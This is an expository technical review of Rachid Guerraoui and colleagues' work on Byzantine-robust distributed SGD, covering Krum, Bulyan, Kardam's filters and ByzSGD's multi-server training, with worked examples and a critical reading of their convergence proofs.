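# Rachid Guerraoui's work on asynchronous Byzantine machine learning and on training without a trusted server

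## Background: training one model on machines that may fail or lie

Byzantine machine learning is the study of how to train a model on many machines when some of them break down, work from corrupt data or deliberately send false results. The name comes from distributed computing, where Leslie Lamport and co-authors introduced the Byzantine failure model in 1982 for components that may behave in any way. Rachid Guerraoui, a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, came to the subject from distributed computing, and much of his research concerns how networked computers reach agreement and pass on information reliably. In a 2025 interview with ACM, the computing society, he said the most important challenge of machine learning is robustness, meaning the ability to build trustworthy models without trusting any single data source or machine. He shares credit for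 defining the field with Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Sébastien Rouault and Julien Stainer.

Three papers followed that early work. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (2018), by Guerraoui, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi, Rhicheek Patra and Mahsa Taziki, presented Kardam, which lets machines contribute at different speeds. *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), by Guerraoui, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi, Arsany Guirguis and Rouault, built robust training into TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. Both systems rely on one trusted central server. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019, revised 2020) presented ByzSGD, which spreads the server's job over several machines, some of which may also be Byzantine. Guerraoui wrote it with El Mhamdi, Guirguis, Lê Nguyên Hoang and Rouault, and all five declared equal contributions. Guerraoui's laboratory web page lists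 every one of these co-authors except Hoang among his former doctoral students.

### One step of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does with them. The gradient is a vector that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the parameters lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient requires the whole dataset, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and repeats the step many thousands of times.

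Estimating gradients is the expensive part, and it splits easily across machines. In the usual arrangement a parameter server holds the model and n workers do the estimating:

1. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers.
2. Each worker draws a mini-batch and computes a gradient V on it.
3. The server combines the n gradients into one vector with an aggregation rule F.
4. The server moves the parameters: new x = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ is a small step size, the learning rate.

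F is usually the average, which a single bad worker can ruin. For example, if five workers are training a model with one parameter, four honest workers might send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 while the fifth sends −100. The average is −19.2, so the server takes a step in the wrong direction that is about nineteen times too long. The median is 0.9. Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1, inside the range of the honest values.

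Averaging puts no limit on the damage one worker can do. A worker who knows that the other four gradients add up to 4 can make the average equal any number U by sending 5U − 4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that a single Byzantine worker can dictate the result of any rule that adds up the gradients with fixed nonzero weights, in any number of dimensions.

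### What a Byzantine machine may do

A Byzantine machine may crash, send numbers corrupted by a software bug, compute correct gradients on mislabelled data, or be controlled by an attacker. Designers treat these cases alike, because a method that tolerates the worst behaviour also tolerates the milder kinds. They assume that at most f machines are Byzantine, but do not know which ones.

All three papers assume that Byzantine workers may collude and may know what the honest workers are sending before choosing their own gradients. The AggregaThor paper also gives them unlimited computing power and access to the full training set. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call their adversary omniscient but not omnipotent. It reads all network traffic, but it can only send messages from the machines it controls or keep those machines silent. It cannot forge another machine's identity or invent extra machines,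 which would make any limit f meaningless.

Distributed computing has a standard defence against Byzantine machines called state machine replication, in which several copies of a program agree on every operation. It could protect a single server, and the Kardam and AggregaThor papers cite it to justify assuming a trusted server. It makes little sense for workers, because each is meant to compute a different gradient, and forcing them to agree on one would waste most of that work. This is why researchers are interested in better aggregation rules.

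### Krum and Multi-Krum

If a model has only one parameter, the server can guard against faulty workers by taking the median of the workers' gradients. There is no obvious equivalent of the median for vectors with millions of parameters, and the natural substitute, picking the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, fails. Two colluding workers can defeat this rule. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of the whole group far away, and the other sends exactly that average. The server picks the average because it always minimises the total squared distance.

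Blanchard and colleagues repaired the rule by ignoring remote vectors. Their rule, Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, gives each gradient a score: the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, which wastes less of the honest work. Applied to the five workers above, with f = 1, each gradient has two neighbours that count:

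| Gradient | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 |
| −100 | 0.8 and 0.9 | about 20,341 |

Multi-Krum with m = 2 averages 0.9 and 1.1 and returns 1.0.

Krum can still choose a Byzantine gradient if it is close enough to the honest ones, but the proof shows that this does limited harm. To be chosen, the Byzantine gradient must score no worse than any honest gradient. Each honest gradient leaves f + 1 of the other vectors out of its neighbourhood. At most f of those can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and that honest vector is at least as far away as any Byzantine neighbour. Distances between honest gradients therefore limit every term in the chosen gradient's score, and so limit how far it can be from the true gradient. The argument needs n ≥ 2f + 3, so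 tolerating one Byzantine worker requires at least five workers, and 19 workers can tolerate eight. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) slightly alters the rule so that it works whenever f is below n/2, the best possible threshold.

Besides having enough honest workers, the convergence proof requires their gradients to agree closely. Their standard deviation, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, must be smaller than the length of the true gradient. For 19 workers and f = 4, the factor is about 9.6, so the standard deviation must stay below roughly a tenth of that length. Larger mini-batches help, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of their size. But the proof requires the condition to hold at every point, and near a flat point of the loss the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so the standard deviation would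 have to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later checked real training runs with mini-batches of 100 and one assumed Byzantine worker, and found that they violated Multi-Krum's condition.

It is also somewhat unclear who first proved that Multi-Krum is robust. The 2017 proof covers Krum, the case m = 1. An appendix to the 2019 AggregaThor paper extends it to every m up to n − f − 2, arguing that all the chosen gradients lie in a cone around the true gradient, so their average does too. Yet Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call their result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, and El Mhamdi is an author of both papers. They measure robustness differently, as the worst possible ratio between the squared error of the output and the variance of the honest gradients, but they also write that no theoretical guarantee existed before. The weak step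 in the 2019 argument is its assumption that the m-th best gradient scores at least as well as every honest one, which holds in general only for the best gradient. At least two honest gradients always rank below the m-th, so the step looks repairable, but the 2026 proof is safer to rely on.

### Weak and strong resilience

Damaskinos and colleagues, in the AggregaThor paper, call a rule weakly Byzantine resilient if training converges to a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, despite f Byzantine workers. This is a modest guarantee for a neural network, because the loss has many such points, some of them belonging to poor models, and an attacker may be able to choose which one training reaches. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) raised this objection to the rules then available, including Krum, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*.

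The attack works because Krum compares whole vectors by distance. If two honest gradients differ by about 1 in each of d coordinates, they are about √d apart, just as a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2 and a cube has one of √3. A rule based on distance has to accept gaps of that size, so a Byzantine worker can match the honest gradients in every coordinate but one and differ by about √d in that one. The small image classifier in the AggregaThor experiments has 1.75 million parameters, which makes √d about 1,300. The worker can therefore push a single parameter by about 1,300 times the usual difference between honest workers, using a gradient that is no farther from the others than an honest one. Repeated over many steps, such pushes can steer the model towards a bad flat point.

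Strong resilience closes this gap by requiring, in addition to convergence, that every coordinate of the output lie, on average, within a constant multiple of 1/√d of the same coordinate in some honest gradient. If honest gradients are a total distance of 1 apart, they differ by roughly 1/√d in a typical coordinate, so the attacker can no longer concentrate the whole distance in one parameter. The definition restricts each update but does not by itself guarantee an accurate final model.

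El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan, a rule that works in two stages. With n workers, up to f of them Byzantine, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f gradients. Then, separately for each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With seven workers and one Byzantine, it selects five gradients and averages three values per coordinate. The median lies between honest values in every coordinate, so a Byzantine gradient that is close to the honest ones in most coordinates still can't shift the result far in another. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so a system of 19 workers can tolerate only four Byzantine ones, half as many as under Multi-Krum.

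Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attacker. The AggregaThor paper argues that Multi-Krum is often enough, because finding a harmful gradient that still passes takes at least on the order of nd/ε operations, where ε is the precision the attacker needs. With 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹, that is 10²⁰ operations per step. However, the paper gives no reason why an attack would need that much precision. At a precision of 10⁻³, the same formula gives 10¹⁴ operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds.

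### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

The original Krum works in synchronous rounds. Every honest worker computes its gradient on the same version of the model, and the server treats a missing gradient as zero. Later papers relax this synchrony in two ways and use the word "asynchronous" for both.

In Kardam, the server updates the model asynchronously, acting on each gradient as it arrives without waiting for the other workers. If a worker computes a gradient from version 40 of the model and delivers it when the server has reached version 47, the gradient has a staleness of 7. The server has to distinguish honest but outdated gradients like this one from false ones.

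ByzSGD assumes an asynchronous network, where messages may take any amount of time and no machine can tell a slow partner from a silent one. Training still goes step by step, and each update uses only gradients computed at that step, so staleness in Kardam's sense does not arise. Each machine waits for a quorum, a set number of replies, and then moves on without the rest. AggregaThor is closer to ByzSGD in this respect than Kardam is, since it trains synchronously over a network it describes as asynchronous, but it assumes that even Byzantine workers send something at every step.

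### The assumption of identical data

All three papers assume that honest workers draw their data independently from the same distribution. Every honest gradient is then a noisy estimate of the same vector, and larger mini-batches bring these estimates closer together, so a gradient far from the others is evidence of a fault.

When workers hold different data, honest gradients differ however much each worker samples. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) notes that identical data are rare in federated learning, where phones or institutions train a shared model on data that never leave them. The problem also affects the field's motivating examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues imagine a hospital or bank training a model across its branches, which seldom serve the same public. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum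 paper, lists biased local datasets among the causes of failure. That would put an honest clinic with unusual patients in the same class as an attacker.

No aggregation rule can fully remove the problem. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) shows why with an example about regression slopes, and the same arithmetic applies to gradients. Suppose three of five workers report 0, one reports −a and one reports a, and exactly one of the five is Byzantine. The honest average is −a/4 if the worker reporting a is Byzantine, and a/4 if the worker reporting −a is. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so any fixed rule must be wrong by at least a/4 in one of the two cases. Unlimited data at each worker would not help, because the Byzantine worker can perfectly imitate an honest worker with a different dataset. The squared error,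 a²/16, is a third of the variance among the honest reports, which matches the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) that Bareilles and colleagues give for every aggregation rule. Larger mini-batches shrink that variance and the unavoidable error when the workers have identical data, but part of both remains when their data differ.

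## What is proved when workers answer at different speeds: Kardam

Krum and similar rules find a bad gradient by comparing it with others from the same version of the model. A server that updates the model whenever a gradient arrives has only one gradient for each update. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* that this is why asynchrony and Byzantine resilience are hard to combine, since there is no averaging step for a robust rule to replace. The server could keep earlier gradients for comparison, but those belong to older versions of the model, so it would need to know how the gradient changes as the model moves. The Hessian matrix, which fully describes that change, has d² entries for a model with d parameters, or about three trillion when d is 1.75 million.

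Staleness also makes honest gradients look Byzantine. Damaskinos and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that "asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behavior." Take a model with one parameter x and loss x²/2, so that the gradient equals x. A worker reads the model at x = 4 and computes a gradient of 4. By the time this gradient arrives, other workers have moved the model to x = −1, where the true gradient is −1. The honest worker's gradient now has the wrong sign and is four times as large as the true one, and a Byzantine worker could have sent the same number.

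Kardam uses two filters to accept or reject each gradient, and a dampening function to set the weight of each one it accepts.

### The Lipschitz filter

If the model has barely moved, the gradient of a smooth loss can't have changed much. The Lipschitz coefficient K expresses this as a limit: between two models, the gradient changes by at most K times the distance between them. Kardam does not need to know K, because each worker p estimates it from its own last two gradients and the two models on which it computed them:

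K̂ₚ = ‖gₚ − gₚ(previous)‖ / ‖xₚ − xₚ(previous)‖

When a gradient gₚ arrives, the server calculates a similar ratio, using the gradient g_q behind its most recent update and the distance that update moved the model:

K̂ₚ(server) = ‖gₚ − g_q‖ / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

It accepts gₚ only if this ratio is no larger than the (n − f)/n quantile of the workers' coefficients. With n = 10 and f = 3, this quantile is the seventh smallest coefficient. Suppose the seven honest workers report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. If the three Byzantine workers report 50, 60 and 70, the threshold is 1.5, the largest honest value. If they all report 0, the threshold is 1.1, the fourth smallest honest value. Whatever the Byzantine workers report, the threshold stays between the smallest and largest honest values.

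The earlier example, with loss x²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, shows how the filter works. The last update used a gradient of 2.0 and moved the model from 2.0 to 1.8, a distance of 0.2. The filter's threshold is 1.5.

| Arriving gradient | Distance from the last gradient | Ratio | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8, honest and fresh | 0.2 | 1.0 | accept |
| 3.0, honest but computed at x = 3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | reject |
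| −18, Byzantine | 20 | 100 | reject |
| 2.3, Byzantine | 0.3 | 1.5 | accept |

The test requires only one distance between vectors and a search through n numbers. It catches crude attacks, but it also rejects stale honest gradients, because their distance from the last one reflects many updates while the denominator covers only one. Damaskinos and colleagues accept that the filter will drop some honest workers, those that are faster or slower than the rest when the loss is more curved where they are.

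The last row of the table is more troubling because the server rejects an honest gradient. After accepting 2.3, the server moves the model to 1.57, where a fresh honest gradient is also 1.57. That differs from 2.3 by 0.73 after a step of only 0.23, a ratio of about 3.2, so the server rejects it. The filter compares each new gradient with the last accepted one, and if that one was false, the next honest gradient can look like the outlier. This may partly explain why, in the tests of *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), Kardam under attack filtered out honest gradients about as often as Byzantine ones.

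### Why the server must ration each worker

A Byzantine worker could exploit the same weakness by sending several gradients in a row, each close to the last. In the example, each gradient may be 15% larger than the one before, so ten in a row could quadruple the gradient's size while the true gradient shrinks.

Damaskinos and colleagues prove that no distributed SGD method can tolerate even one Byzantine worker if there is no limit on delays and no limit on how many gradients in a row the server may accept from one worker. Because honest workers can be arbitrarily late, the Byzantine worker may answer before all of them every time. The server could then train entirely on that worker's gradients, which may point anywhere, so the model might never converge.

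They suggest a second proof, in which a method that contradicted the theorem could solve asynchronous Byzantine consensus, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed to be impossible in 1985. The direct argument is more reliable, because they do not explain how the method would solve consensus, and the 1985 result concerns deterministic protocols, whereas SGD draws random samples.

Kardam's frequency filter limits how often the server accepts gradients from any group of f workers. The server lists the workers that sent the last 2f accepted gradients and adds the sender of the new one, which makes 2f + 1 entries. If any f workers together appear more than f times, the server rejects the new gradient. At most f workers are Byzantine, so at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers.

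Damaskinos and colleagues describe the aim as limiting a single worker to f successive gradients, but the rule is much stricter than that. Take the f workers that appear most often in the list:

1. The list must contain at least f different workers. With fewer, some group of f workers would account for all 2f + 1 entries, which is more than f.
2. Each of the f most frequent workers therefore appears at least once, so together they appear at least f times.
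3. The filter allows them at most f appearances, so each appears exactly once.
4. No other worker appears more often than these, so nobody appears twice.

Any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients must therefore come from 2f + 1 different workers. With f = 3, once the server accepts a worker's gradient, it accepts no more from that worker until it has accepted gradients from six others.

How much this matters depends on the number of spare workers. With 100 workers and f = 3, the server can easily find seven different ones. With ten workers, it can manage as long as all of them answer, because the seven fastest can supply most of the gradients. But if three Byzantine workers stay silent, only seven remain, and every run of seven accepted gradients must include one from each. The eighth gradient must then come from the same worker as the first, the ninth from the same worker as the second,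 and so on. Because the workers must take turns in a fixed order, training can go no faster than the slowest honest worker, which is the delay that asynchronous updates were meant to avoid.

Damaskinos and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, which leaves open how far the filter is "too harsh for asynchronous schemes" and notes that it can lead to a randomly shuffled round-robin schedule. The impossibility theorem does not require a schedule this strict, since any finite limit on runs would avoid its premise. The filter also depends on knowing which worker sent each gradient, a requirement that *Zeno++* (2019) objects to.

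### Dampening stale gradients

A gradient that passes both filters may still be out of date, so Kardam multiplies it by a weight Λ(τ) that falls as its staleness τ rises:

new x = x − γ · Λ(τ) · g

A fresh gradient has a weight of 1. The designer can choose any strictly decreasing function. DynSGD, an earlier asynchronous method with no Byzantine protection, uses 1/(1 + τ), and one of the functions that Damaskinos and colleagues tried is exp(−0.2τ):

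| Staleness | 1/(1 + τ) | exp(−0.2τ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.368 |
| 12 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.018 |

The exponential function gives more weight to moderately stale gradients and less to very stale ones. The two curves cross at a staleness between 13 and 14. The exponential function is a sensible choice if most gradients arrive a few updates late and a small number arrive extremely late.

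In Kardam's convergence theorem, dampening has an effect only if the server collects several gradients before each update, which Kardam permits. The theorem uses a learning rate that the server divides by the total weight of the gradients in the update. If an update uses one gradient, the total weight is Λ(τ), so the division cancels the dampening exactly, and a gradient with a staleness of 20 moves the model as far as a fresh one of the same length. With several gradients, the update is a weighted average that favours fresher ones.

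Damaskinos and colleagues also derive a condition under which the exponential function exp(−ατ) converges faster than 1/(1 + τ). α must be greater than 1/e, or about 0.37. Since α = 0.2 does not satisfy this condition, the analysis does not explain any advantage exp(−0.2τ) has in practice.

### What the theorems establish

One theorem puts the fraction of useful updates under filtering between (n − 2f)/(n − f) and (n − f)/n. For n = 10 and f = 3, these limits are 4/7 and 7/10. The upper limit applies when every worker is honest, because the threshold still excludes the three largest coefficients. The lower limit applies when three Byzantine workers keep their coefficients tiny and take three of the seven accepted places, leaving four for the seven honest workers.

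Damaskinos and colleagues define the fraction as a share of all updates delivered to the server, which would be 4/10 under attack, while 4/7 is the share of honest gradients that survive. The proof also counts the workers whose own coefficients are below the threshold, whereas the filter tests the server's ratio. A worker's coefficient and the server's ratio can differ widely, as the stale gradient in the earlier table shows, so an actual run could lose more honest gradients than the theorem allows.

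Damaskinos and colleagues define Byzantine resilience as the true gradient converging to zero with probability one despite f Byzantine workers, and they claim in the abstract that Kardam achieves this. They assume that honest gradients are correct on average, that their standard deviation is at most √d·σ, where σ is the noise in a typical coordinate, and that the loss has a finite Lipschitz coefficient K. They also assume that, far enough from the origin, a step against the gradient leads back towards the origin, and they require n > 3f + 1. Their experiments, with n = 10 and f = 3, fall one worker short of this requirement but meet the condition given on the poster, f ≤ n/3.

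From these assumptions they derive a guarantee about direction, in four steps:

1. Because of the frequency filter, at least one of the last f + 1 accepted gradients is honest.
2. The Lipschitz filter limits the difference between each accepted gradient and the next to K times the distance the model moved.
3. The learning rate falls towards zero, so these differences become negligible, and the newest accepted gradient must be close to the recent honest one.
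4. The honest gradient is, on average, within √d·σ of the true gradient, so the newest one is too, apart from a small remainder.

Suppose the true gradient has length 5 and the noise √d·σ is 2. The average accepted gradient then lies within about 24 degrees of the true direction, and training makes progress. But if the true gradient shrinks to length 2, a vector within distance 2 of it may be zero, and if the true gradient shrinks further, such a vector may point the opposite way. The guarantee therefore ends once the gradient is as small as the noise. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge this condition in their supplementary proofs and argue that it is mild, but no later step in the proofs shows that the gradient shrinks from there to zero. Larger mini-batches would let training get closer to zero, but the guarantee would still end before reaching it.

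The derivation also has gaps. It treats the honest gradient in step 4 as an estimate for the model the server held when the gradient arrived, which is true only of fresh gradients. If staleness had an upper limit, the shrinking learning rate would correct the error, but Kardam is supposed to allow any delay.

Step 2 is also doubtful, because it uses the true coefficient K in place of the filter's threshold, which comes from noisy gradients. If two mini-batches give gradients that differ by 1 through sampling alone, and the model moved by 0.001 in between, the estimated coefficient is about 1,000 even where the loss is almost flat. As the learning rate falls, the threshold rises, so the permitted difference between successive gradients need not shrink. The proof that the parameters stay in a bounded region relies on a cap on step length that is missing from the stated update rule.

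A separate theorem gives a convergence rate. It limits the average squared length of the gradient over T updates to some terms that shrink as T grows, plus

dσ² + 2DKσ√d + K²D² = (√d·σ + KD)²

where D is the radius of the region that contains the parameters. This remainder is the same after a million updates as after a thousand. Even with perfect gradients (σ = 0), K²D² is left, and that is a very weak result. If the loss has a flat point at the centre of the region, the definition of K already implies that no gradient in the region is longer than KD. The theorem then promises nothing that would not hold without any training.

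The shrinking terms are also a problem when the server updates on single gradients, because they contain the largest value of 1/Λ(τ) that occurs during training. For Λ(τ) = exp(−0.2τ), this value is about 55 at a staleness of 20, and it is unbounded if delays are unbounded. So the proofs do not establish the almost-sure convergence that the abstract claims. The results that hold are the impossibility theorem and the frequency filter's guarantee that a majority of accepted gradients are honest.

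### Later proofs for asynchronous updates

More recent methods remove the noise barrier by using each worker's history. In *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025), the server stores the latest vector from every worker. When one worker answers, the server replaces that worker's vector and aggregates the whole set again, so it can always compare the new vector with those of other workers. Each vector is a corrected running average of all the gradients its worker has computed, so vectors from workers that have answered more often are more accurate. The aggregation rule therefore weights workers by their number of updates, for example with a weighted median in each coordinate.

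For convex losses, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected gap between the final loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, so four times as many updates halve it. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters. They point out that Kardam and other earlier methods had no guarantee that the error vanishes with more data. Their own guarantee requires that the parameters stay in a bounded region, that each worker's longest delay is within a fixed multiple of its shortest, and that fewer than half of all updates come from Byzantine workers at any point in training. A majority of the workers may be Byzantine if they are slow enough, but one very fast Byzantine worker can break this last assumption.

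*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, with a method called FAR-SIGN. In the method's simplest form, the server keeps a running average of each worker's gradient in every coordinate. When a worker answers, the server uses only the signs of that worker's averages to move each parameter by a fixed amount in the indicated direction. A Byzantine worker that sends −1,000,000 therefore moves the model no farther than one that sends −0.1. The averages adapt faster than the model moves, so the sampling noise in them fades.

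Paul and colleagues prove that with FAR-SIGN the parameters converge with probability one to the set of points where the gradient is zero, as long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. Kardam's definition of resilience requires this kind of result. They describe Kardam as guaranteeing convergence only to a neighbourhood of such a point, which is a generous reading of its proofs. FAR-SIGN's guarantee allows occasional very long delays, provided that staleness has a finite mean square. However, the bound on its speed contains a factor of d^1.5 in this version, which is enormous for a large network. A more important limitation is that the analysis assumes that every worker is equally likely to be the next to answer, or that the server can correct for unequal chances. A Byzantine worker can violate the assumption of equal chances by flooding the server with answers.

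Kardam's frequency filter was designed to prevent flooding. Otsuka and colleagues address the same problem with a method called Throttle, which lets fast workers contribute more than Kardam does. In each round, a worker's first gradient has a weight of 1/n, and its later ones have weights of 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, for some q greater than 1. However many gradients a worker sends, their total weight stays below 1/n + 1/(q − 1). The server also limits the length of each gradient, or of its deviation from a reference vector. The proof does not require a limit on the Byzantine share of updates.

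In exchange, the error no longer vanishes. The bound keeps a term proportional to the square of the number of Byzantine workers divided by (q − 1)², which remains even if honest gradients contain no noise. A larger q reduces this term but brings the method closer to synchronous training. A round ends only when every worker has answered, so a single silent Byzantine worker can keep it from ever ending. The weights of all the other workers then shrink towards zero, and the model stops changing. Kardam's rotation is slow then too, but the frequency filter lets it continue with f workers silent.

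## What is proved when no server is trusted: ByzSGD

Krum, Bulyan and Kardam's filters all run on the server, so they offer no protection against a Byzantine server. Such a server can discard every gradient it receives and send out arbitrary parameters. The workers have no second copy of the model to compare with, so they keep computing honest gradients for a model that an attacker controls.

The natural remedy is to run several servers. State machine replication would keep them identical, but it requires consensus, or exact agreement, on every update and its order. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this impractical. The servers would have to keep exchanging gradients and parameter vectors, which can be several hundred megabytes, over a network that already limits the speed of training. In an asynchronous network, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem also rules out deterministic consensus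 if even one machine may fail.

Their central claim is that training is an easier problem than consensus. Copies of a bank's ledger must match exactly, but SGD is noisy anyway, and two servers whose parameters differ slightly can train equally good models. The honest servers' parameters only have to stay close to one another. This resembles approximate agreement, in which each machine starts with a number and the honest machines must finish with numbers that are close together and within the range of their starting numbers. Unlike deterministic consensus, approximate agreement is possible without any limit on message delays.

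### One step of training

All honest servers start with the same random parameters. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Every server sends its parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker waits for a quorum of models, takes their median in each coordinate and computes a gradient at the resulting model.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
4. Each server waits for a quorum of gradients, combines them by minimum-diameter averaging and updates its own parameters.
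5. Every T steps, the servers also send their parameters to one another, and each takes the coordinate-wise median of a quorum that includes its own.

Most steps need no more rounds of communication than ordinary training, but they need many more messages. With 20 workers and five servers, the machines send 200 vectors per step, compared with 40 when there is only one server.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

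Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) takes q gradients, of which up to f may be Byzantine, and averages the q − f that are closest together. To find them, it measures the diameter of every group of q − f gradients, which is the largest distance between two members, and picks the group with the smallest diameter.

Take the five workers from the Krum example, with honest gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The server waits for four replies and happens to receive 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and a Byzantine gradient. If that gradient is −100, every group containing it has a diameter above 100, so MDA leaves it out. A cleverer attacker might send 0.6:

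| Group | Diameter | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

MDA now returns 0.77, so the attacker has displaced an honest gradient. The damage is limited because the three honest gradients also form a group, with a diameter of 0.4, and the group MDA chooses can't be wider than that. The chosen group also contains at least one honest gradient, so its average is within 0.4 of an honest value.

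This argument requires every group of q − f gradients to include an honest one, so q must be at least 2f + 1. But the server can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f Byzantine workers may never answer. It also can't assume that the missing workers are the Byzantine ones, since they may be slow. So n − f must be at least 2f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1. A system of 19 workers can tolerate six Byzantine ones, two fewer than under synchronous Krum.

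MDA tolerates much more noise than Krum. It requires the standard deviation of honest gradients to be less than (n − f)/2f times the length of the true gradient, where n is the number of gradients received. For 19 gradients and f = 4, that limit is about 1.9 times the length, whereas Krum's is about a tenth of the length. When El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked MDA's condition, mini-batches of 128 satisfied it with one assumed Byzantine worker, but even mini-batches of 256 violated it with five.

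The drawback is the number of groups the server must compare. With 20 workers and f = 6, there are 3,003 groups of eight gradients chosen from 14. With 100 workers and f = 33, there are about 10¹⁹ groups. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the network is the bottleneck and the search therefore adds little time, which can only be true of small systems. They allow a designer to substitute another rule with a similar guarantee, such as Krum.

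### How the median brings the servers together

Even honest servers drift apart, because they receive gradients from different sets of workers and a Byzantine worker can send each server a different gradient. The exchange every T steps is meant to undo this drift.

Suppose there are five servers, one of them Byzantine, and the quorum is four. In one coordinate, the honest servers A, B, C and D hold 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Byzantine server tries to keep them apart by sending −100 to A and B and 100 to C and D:

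| Server | Own value | Honest values received | Byzantine value | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2, 3 | −100 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1, 3 | −100 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 2, 4 | 100 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | 2, 3 | 100 | 3.5 |

The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. The gap between the honest servers' lowest and highest values falls from 3 to 2, despite the attack.

With a quorum of three, A might receive only 3 and −100 besides its own 1, and its median would still be 1. D could also remain at 4. A quorum of 2f + 1 keeps every median within the honest range but may leave the lowest and highest values unchanged. With one more reply, the lowest server must average its value with a higher one, unless the two are equal. The quorum must therefore be at least 2f + 2, and since no server can wait for more than n − f values, n must be at least 3f + 2.

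### A cheaper variant for synchronous networks

If messages arrive within a known time, a server can wait for all honest workers and treat any missing gradient as Byzantine. MDA then needs only an honest majority, so the worker threshold falls to n ≥ 2f + 1. For example, up to nine of 19 workers can be Byzantine.

Synchrony also saves messages. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) introduced a synchronous method called LiuBei, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues merged into the ByzSGD paper the following year. Each worker requests one model per step instead of a whole quorum, going through the servers in rotation from a random starting point. In the system with 20 workers and five servers, this reduces the 200 vectors per step to 120. As the worker no longer has several models to compare, it applies two filters to the one it receives:

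- The Lipschitz filter adapts the idea of Kardam's. The worker predicts the next model from its own last gradient, then computes a new gradient at the model it has received. It divides the change in gradient by the distance it predicted the model would move, and rejects the model if the ratio is above the (n − f)/n quantile of its earlier ratios, where n and f count servers.
- The outliers filter rejects a model that is too far from the worker's prediction.

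If a model fails either test, the worker asks the next server. The worker needs both filters because a Byzantine server could send a very distant model with a plausible gradient, or a nearby one that moves in the wrong direction. The second filter is loose. With 20 workers, f = 8 and the T of 333 that El-Mhamdi and colleagues used, the largest distance from the prediction that it accepts is at least 375 times the length of one reference gradient step.

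The server threshold stays at 3f + 2. The Lipschitz filter accepts about n − f of every n models, and if f of those are Byzantine, the honest ones outnumber them only when n > 3f. Workers could instead aggregate models from all the servers at every step, which requires only n > 2f but loses the saving in messages.

### The convergence proof

The theorem for the asynchronous version concludes that the true gradient tends to zero at every honest server. To prove it, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the servers' disagreement by taking the largest gap between honest servers in each coordinate and adding up these gaps. The proof then has four steps:

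1. The median never widens the spread, because it always lies between honest values.
2. It shrinks the spread on average. In each coordinate, at least half of the honest servers are on one side of the midpoint. If enough of every server's quorum comes from that side, the gap falls to at most three quarters of its size. If the least likely pattern of arrivals has probability ρ, the expected new spread is at most 1 − ρ/4 times the old one.
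3. Gradient updates push the servers apart, but this drift disappears as the learning rate γ falls.
4. Once the servers nearly agree, each one's updates resemble ordinary SGD, for which convergence proofs already exist.

The second and third steps combine into one inequality:

expected new spread ≤ (1 + 3dγK − ρ/4) · old spread + 6dγhs

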